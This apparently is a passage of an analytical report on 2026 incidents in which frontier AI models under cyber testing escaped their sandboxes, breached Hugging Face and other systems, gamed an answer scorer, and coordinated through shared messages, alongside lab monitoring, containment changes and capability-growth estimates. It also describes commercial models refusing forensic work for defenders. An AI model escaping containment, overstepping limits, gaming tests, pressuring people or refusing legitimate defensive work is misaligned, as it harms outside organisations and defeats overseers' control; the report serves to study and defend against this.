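The denial therefore depends on counting only Anthropic's own network as part of its security. Anthropic chose to run models without cyber safeguards in a partner's environment, and it could have required proof that the sandbox was sealed, as it does now. Because it had no second layer of protection, one mistake by the partner put a skilled hacking model on the internet.

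The January incident makes the denial less convincing because it shows that one of this partner's tests had an open connection months before Anthropic disclosed the problem. If anyone had noticed at the time, Anthropic could have checked the partner's other tests before running newer models in them. The incidents are good evidence of weak oversight of testing, even if they show little about the security of the company's servers.

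### Internet access that AISI had granted

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute made 122 runs with seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It deliberately gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%).

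These percentages are hard to apply to other tests. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. But in some runs, a model went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close, that avoiding harm depended on people being careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable model.

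The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, on the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI told GitHub, the code-hosting platform where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to remove what the models had left behind.

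No model tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its other systems, so the incident did not test how strong the sandbox was. The weakness was that AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and, as it admits, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Out-Law notes that AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

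### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran in sandboxes that had no direct internet access but could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. The models exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

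OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. Neither model had the protections of OpenAI's public products. The company had invested heavily in monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not use them during the tests.

The models ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI raised the number of compromised services to four, according to Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The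 models also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

| Date | What the models did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team saw some of this around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took over the shared service during a test | Investigated an alert and decided that the test need not stop |
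| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, removed the access it had found, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through another flaw | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of the research cluster | Detected the activity, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident |

Almost eight weeks passed between the models first reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to act. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff decided to let the test continue. In early July they repaired the service that the models were using to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about this use or understand why it mattered. The models regained internet access a day after testing resumed.

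OpenAI's isolation had flaws that the models could find, and the people who received the warnings did not recognise how serious they were. A better sandbox would have helped only with the first failure. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

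The models started inside OpenAI's research environment with working credentials for the shared service, advantages an outside attacker would lack. The incident doesn't show that a criminal or a foreign agency could have taken over the same cluster from outside, and control of that cluster isn't the same as access to model weights. But it is the strongest public evidence that a lab's security lags behind its own models' ability to attack from inside, because the models got past OpenAI's isolation and did so again after it was repaired.

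### A thousand agents sharing discoveries

The scale of the incident also raises a question about how testers measure skill. About 1,200 agents were involved from 7 to 13 July, each in a separate sandbox, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but by sharing what they found, they could do much more than any one of them could alone.

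Testing one agent at a time doesn't measure what hundreds could do together, so GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy don't establish that the model poses little danger to a hardened network. A lab that runs thousands of agents has to contain all of them at once. The failures also aren't directly comparable with the July break-in, because the research model, not Sol, led it.

Hard tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident, compared with the 22% expected if they had discussed all tasks equally. Greenblatt reports that the agents had found a cheat that worked across the test within the first four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Many continued because they thought the scorer also checked how they had found the answer.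 OpenAI's version did not, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

Some agents refused to take part after recognising that the activity was unethical, and others objected to particular steps. This is a mildly encouraging sign about the models, but it helps a security team little because the agents that did take part were enough to carry out the attack.

### Hugging Face as the defender

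Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, using an AI system that sorts security alerts. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers.

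The attacking models had no such restrictions. Safeguards that don't distinguish investigators from intruders can leave a victim with a weaker model than the attacker's. Labs could reduce this problem by approving security teams for less restricted access before an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack four days later. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were stunts to show off new models, but this sequence makes the Hugging Face case hard to explain that way.

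Outsiders have examined part of OpenAI's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and one contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They studied how the agents behaved and worked together, not the strength of OpenAI's network. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main technical findings, but that was not an independent inspection of its current defences.

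### The Medicare portal and Meta's case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

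These facts don't establish whether the agent got in through an unsecured entry point, misused access it had been given or bypassed a security control, but they do show a serious delay. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' involvement within about a day of detecting suspicious activity, whereas the Australian government waited about three months to be told. OpenAI may have found the breach late or reported it late. Either would be a weakness, because a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or fix the flaw.

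Martin's account of that summer's incidents includes Meta. Most of the models involved used basic means, which fit an open door or misused access better than a broken barrier, but this general description isn't enough to classify Meta's case. It does suggest that better passwords and fewer exposed credentials would have prevented some of the damage, however skilled the models were.

### How many incidents there have been

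The number of incidents depends heavily on the definition. Axios reported on 26 September 2026 that tens of thousands were under investigation. METR had documented 44, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's list covers agents from major developers that acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Its total is far lower than the Axios figure even though these criteria include cases in which no outside system was at risk.

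A count in the tens of thousands almost certainly includes events much milder than a break-in at another company. It may also include every run or action as a separate incident, which would greatly raise the total. AISI's case could count as one incident, as 10 if each run is counted, or as 19 if each action is. The Hugging Face case could count as one incident, or as about 1,200 if each agent that broke the rules is counted.

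The automated first pass of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts because they contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. After review, only the same four incidents remained. If a lab reported everything its first filter flagged, it would look far more dangerous than a competitor that reported only confirmed break-ins, even if their models had behaved the same way.

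The most useful measure of infrastructure security would be a count of confirmed cases in which a model acted on a system without permission, with a record of how the model reached the system and how long the lab took to notice. The known cases are too few, and labs have searched for them too unevenly, to show which lab contains its models best. Anthropic found its fourth case only because METR's review led staff to more transcripts, and a lab that never searched would have reported no cases even if some had occurred.

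### Changes to test environments

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It built a monitor that checks a model's actions as they happen. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added similar monitoring to them.

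Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards have to follow new rules. They should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also tell the model what is out of bounds. Anthropic wants them to instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, because that statement may be false, as it was in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

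In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. The cyber filters on its public Fable 5 model would also have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious of them, the Mythos 5 case. This supports Anthropic's move from a single defence to several layers, since a lab relying on that monitor alone would not have caught the case.

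AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It could then resume most of its work. Internet access used to be standard, but testers now have to justify it for each evaluation. They also check that the model can solve a task by the intended route.

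OpenAI went further by cutting off internet access for frontier models in training, Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Alspach reports that some security experts had called for this kind of separation in July, arguing that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models most skilled at hacking. The disadvantage is that a fully sealed test may understate what a model could do outside, because real attackers have internet access.

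*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, advises testers to limit permissions, use credentials that expire quickly and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's experience supports the advice about shutdowns, because its staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but had no clear rule that they should. The company has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run.

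Labs are also trying to make models less inclined to break the rules. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating had earned rewards or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to complete its task. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

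Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents, and events since August give that view some support. The configuration error behind OpenAI's September pause came to light after the company had hardened its research systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company then had its strongest models attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these flaws in a planned exercise than to learn of them from a victim, but they were still there after the hardening.

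The newest models still overstep their limits in simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, though Anthropic is cautious about applying simulated results to the real world. In simulations that AISI reported on 28 September, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than the company's earlier models had.

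## Whether the gap is widening

How wide the gap is and whether it is growing are separate questions. The gap can be thought of as the set of methods that an attacker could use and a lab could not stop. Suppose one lab faces twelve such methods in January. By December it has dealt with five, but better models have made three new ones practical. Its gap is still wide, at ten methods, but it has narrowed. Another lab goes from two methods to four, so its gap has doubled even though it is the safer of the two.

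There is much better evidence about attackers' progress than about defenders'. AISI has tracked models' cyber skill since 2023 and can compare old and new models on the same tasks. The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026 describe only that point in time, and there are no earlier ratings by the same reviewers to compare them with.

### How fast skill is growing

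AISI tracks skill with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed people on more than a third of its puzzles and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the puzzles with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

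AISI estimates the rate of growth by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025, this gave a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

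If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. If a model can reliably do a 16-minute task, its successor a year later could do a 45-minute task at the 8-month rate, or a 94-minute task at the 4.7-month rate. Revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 therefore roughly doubles the horizon expected after a year.

Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that involved ten professional security experts. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software engineering, a broader but related skill.

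| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Leaving any one model out of AISI's February estimate gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which still means at least fivefold growth in a year. The estimate is weaker for long tasks, because the suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12.

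The growth rate also depends on the token limit. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the February estimate would cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, or roughly seventeenfold growth in a year. The conversion is rough because the two figures cover different sets of models, but it suggests that the published trend understates how fast capability grows for an attacker willing to pay for more computing.

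The puzzles cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and nobody has shown how an extra hour of task length changes the chance of reaching a lab's weights. A sixfold longer horizon therefore does not mean that a lab is six times easier to steal from. Progress is also uneven, and newer models do worse than the ones they replaced on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

The November results on Zero Energy point in the same direction as the curve but don't extend it, because AISI does not use its cyber ranges to calculate horizons. AISI described the results as showing a rapid advance since April, when a model first finished its easier range. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

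### How soon outsiders have the same skill

An outside attacker who wants a model without safeguards usually has to wait for an open-weight one. AISI estimated that this wait was 4 to 7 months in summer 2026 and had been getting shorter.

On the 4.7-month doubling trend, a model 4 months behind has a horizon about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model 7 months behind has one about 36% as long. If the frontier speeds up, the same lag leaves a larger difference in skill. A shorter lag in months doesn't always mean outsiders are closer to the best models in skill, but it does mean a lab has less time before outsiders can use models as capable as its best ones today.

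*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, which gives some indication of whether open-weight developers can match the jump that closed models made in April. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16, so by this measure Kimi K3 was about five months behind the closed models.

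Kimi K3 was further behind at exploiting flaws in browser software. On 41 recent flaws, it never managed to run its own commands, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. This test alone doesn't establish a lag in months, but it shows that an open-weight model can keep up at moving through a weak network while trailing badly at browser exploitation, one of the skills a lab should worry about most.

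If open-weight models' lag has stayed at 4 to 7 months, an equivalent of April's Mythos Preview should have appeared between August and November 2026. Once such a model is available, a lab has to plan for attacks from anyone who can pay for the computing to run it. By then, the lab has had those few months to fix the vulnerabilities that its own equally skilled model could find.

### How long stronger defences take

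A lab can put some defences in place within 4 to 7 months. It can speed up patching, close accounts and block network connections in weeks or months. Most of the measures that separate SL3 from the higher levels take longer because they depend on hardware, buildings and people outside the lab's security team.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo judged that the United States was still years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. He proposed a two-to-three-year national effort to get the security tools ready. If it had started when he wrote, in 2025, it would finish in 2027 or 2028, and labs would still have to adopt the tools.

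No existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a leading state's top-priority operation. Nevo wants the government to start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that can run models but not train them, and then build full-scale data centres for tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on what engineers learn from the previous one, so the work would be slow, and extra money would save only some of the time.

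Hardware has a similar problem. Chips and servers need protection against people with physical access and against attackers who infer secrets from timing or stray signals. Nevo wants public research funding to develop these protections at least until prototypes work in realistic conditions. The protections would then still need to be manufactured and installed. The US government already has some techniques for preventing tampering but has been reluctant to share them.

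Vetting staff may also be slow, because Nevo thinks thorough screening may require changes to employment law. The rules covering American nuclear plants offer a precedent. Securing software is slow because leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines. He wants government researchers to develop ways to rewrite insecure parts and prove mathematically that critical ones behave as intended.

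Nevo's timetable covers SL5 but gives no date for SL4. SL4 probably takes less time because it doesn't require near-complete isolation, but it also depends on specialised hardware, which a lab can't get by reassigning engineers for a few months.

Over the two to three years before the defences were ready, the length of the tasks the best models can handle would double three to four and a half times at AISI's slower rate, and five to nearly eight times at the faster one. Even the slower rate would make those tasks at least eight times as long. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and growth may slow.

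### Anthropic's hardening programme

Anthropic began the best-documented attempt to speed up a lab's defences in early April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company gives three causes. Mythos appealed to well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that ordinary access rules and monitoring were not built for, and the company was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security operation of fixed capacity would fall behind.

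The programme took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

Two of the results, fewer accounts with standing access and a default block on outgoing traffic, close off routes to the weights. A thief who takes over an account with standing access can start copying files without anyone's approval. Without that access, the thief also needs a second person to make a mistake. Blocking outgoing traffic by default closes connections that nobody remembered were open. Both changes work even when defenders don't know which flaw an attacker will use, so they should keep some of their value against better models.

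Anthropic has not published how many accounts it removed or how its defences performed before and after. At the end of August, after the summer's incidents, it said improving its defences was even more urgent than it had believed.

Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down, so it has some reason to stress how hard it is to keep up. But its judgement is more credible because it stopped most feature development for the programme while preparing to sell shares, which a company would hardly do to make a political point.

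Anthropic's August risk report expects the problem to get harder, according to rud.is, for these reasons:

- New computing capacity keeps coming online at different providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try.
- Models' capabilities improve faster than defences mature, so motivated attackers become too sophisticated to stop reliably.
- Stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of getting a model's skill close.

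Only the point about capabilities depends on models getting better at hacking. If their skill stopped improving, Anthropic would still be adding data centres and thieves would still have more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic has more control over the data centres, because it could keep its best models off a provider's servers until that provider met a stricter standard. It would then have less computing power while competitors used more.

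### The cost to research

Security competes with research for people and time. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026 to strengthen their controls, and some of Anthropic's training environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

A longer delay followed in the autumn, when Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company will use the time to develop new protections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

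CyberScoop's summary of Johnson's article describes this as a delay to the model's release. Delaying training helps infrastructure security more than delaying release, because there is no new model to steal or contain until training starts.

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 23% in six weeks. A six-week delay is therefore a noticeable setback for a lab in a close race, but it is short compared with the years that SL5 would take. The delay reduces the danger from inside the company and gives Anthropic's security team time, but it slows only Anthropic's own model. Outside attackers can still use whatever other developers release in the meantime.

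The everyday delays that security controls cause are less visible than pauses and harder to measure. A researcher may have to wait for a colleague to approve access, or be unable to download a software package because the cluster blocks outside connections. These delays also lead staff to ask for exceptions so they can finish urgent work, and each exception can reopen a route that a control had closed.

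Nevo argues that a lab that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its main competitors don't. He also thinks labs have too little reason to spend, because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. Both arguments imply that labs will tighten security more slowly than they could. But the delays of 2026 show that a serious incident or a worrying enough model can make a lab accept a disadvantage anyway.

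### The labs' head start

Some think the gap may be stable or closing because labs have the strongest models first and can use them for defence. Anthropic was already using its unreleased Model 2 heavily inside the company by August, for work such as writing software and automating engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). If a lab's model finds a flaw in the lab's own sandboxes and staff fix it, neither outsiders nor later models can exploit that flaw.

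There is good evidence that AI helps defenders find and fix flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Labs run a lot of this software, so they benefit from other people's repairs as well as their own.

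The weak point in defence comes after a model finds a flaw. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can automate more easily because they can clearly see whether an attack worked. Defenders often can't tell whether a change has made the system safer. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a bad patch can cut off the company's staff or break a service, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it (Martin). Chismon does not think organisations can rely on autonomous defence yet.

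Labs are better placed than most organisations to get round this. They have skilled engineers, more computing power than almost anyone, and cloud systems on which they can test changes first. But their systems are unusual and change all the time, and a patch that interrupts a large training run is expensive. Chismon's argument is a reason to expect labs' defence to speed up less than attack does, but it doesn't show that defence will fall behind at every lab.

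A search for technical mistakes also won't correct a poor decision about what to allow. On 7 July 2026 AISI published a case study of its engineers using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform. That work could not have prevented the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests later that month, because AISI had left the internet connection open on purpose. Several of the entries on a lab's list, such as bribed employees and careless vendors, aren't flaws in its code either.

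The head start also has a drawback, because until outsiders catch up, the lab is defending itself with the same model it is trying to contain.

### Security that improves in steps

A lab's security can stay level for a year and then jump when a large project is finished, so whether the lab seems to be falling behind or catching up depends on when it is measured. Better models make some defences obsolete, but others hold regardless of the attacker's skill. If hardware limits a link to one gigabyte a day, a more capable model can't push two gigabytes through it. Installing such hardware could considerably reduce, in one step, the number of attack methods a lab has no defence against.

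This is a sound reason to distrust short trends, but it doesn't fit 2026 very well, because Anthropic took a large step and still excluded the same attackers, including states with novel zero-day attacks. The programme probably made Anthropic safer against the attackers it already covered, without covering new ones.

Meanwhile, the skill needed for the excluded attacks was becoming more common. In February, the best model AISI had tested on The Last Ones completed about half of an attack on a weak network. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was finding new zero-days in widely used products. When only well-funded agencies had a steady supply of zero-days, the exclusion covered a few states. As open-weight models catch up, it will cover many more people, even if all of Anthropic's controls work as well as before.

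This is the best evidence that the gap is widening for theft through software flaws. It is partly a forecast, because the models that found those zero-days were tested without cyber safeguards, and outsiders do not yet have versions without them. It also does not cover physical theft or bribery. Models have done little to change those threats, and better vetting or stricter access rules would narrow the gap there.

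### Attacks on live defenders

Test scores probably overstate what models can do against active defenders. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski also describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented results, so the operators had to check its findings by hand.

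An overstated score makes the gap look too large without necessarily exaggerating how fast it is growing. If good defenders halved every model's success rate, newer models would still be ahead of older ones by the same proportion. The trend would be overstated only if models were improving more slowly at beating defenders than at everything else.

There is some evidence that labs' security is keeping pace with their models' offensive skill. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, which is the most encouraging result for a lab with good monitoring. But the comparison covers only two models and few tasks, since the whole suite has just 22 challenges across three skills.

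Labs also have to detect an attack before it succeeds. Hugging Face had working alarms and noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models, but only after the models had copied private code. AISI's monitoring took about three days to flag its own incident. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so a lab that needs a day to investigate an alarm may learn of an attack too late to stop it.

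At the start of November, officials had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise to match the surge in patches. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be true if criminals are using AI in more attacks to do work they used to do by hand, without exploiting many more flaws overall.

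The NCSC attributed the rise largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. A week later it described a major step change in the best models' abilities. Roughly, the first post covered what criminals are using now, and the second covered what labs have on their servers.

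For now, AI mostly makes basic security mistakes quicker to exploit. That matters less for a lab's weight storage, which sits behind several barriers, than for the vendors and test environments around it, where an exposed key or an open connection was enough in most of the 2026 incidents.
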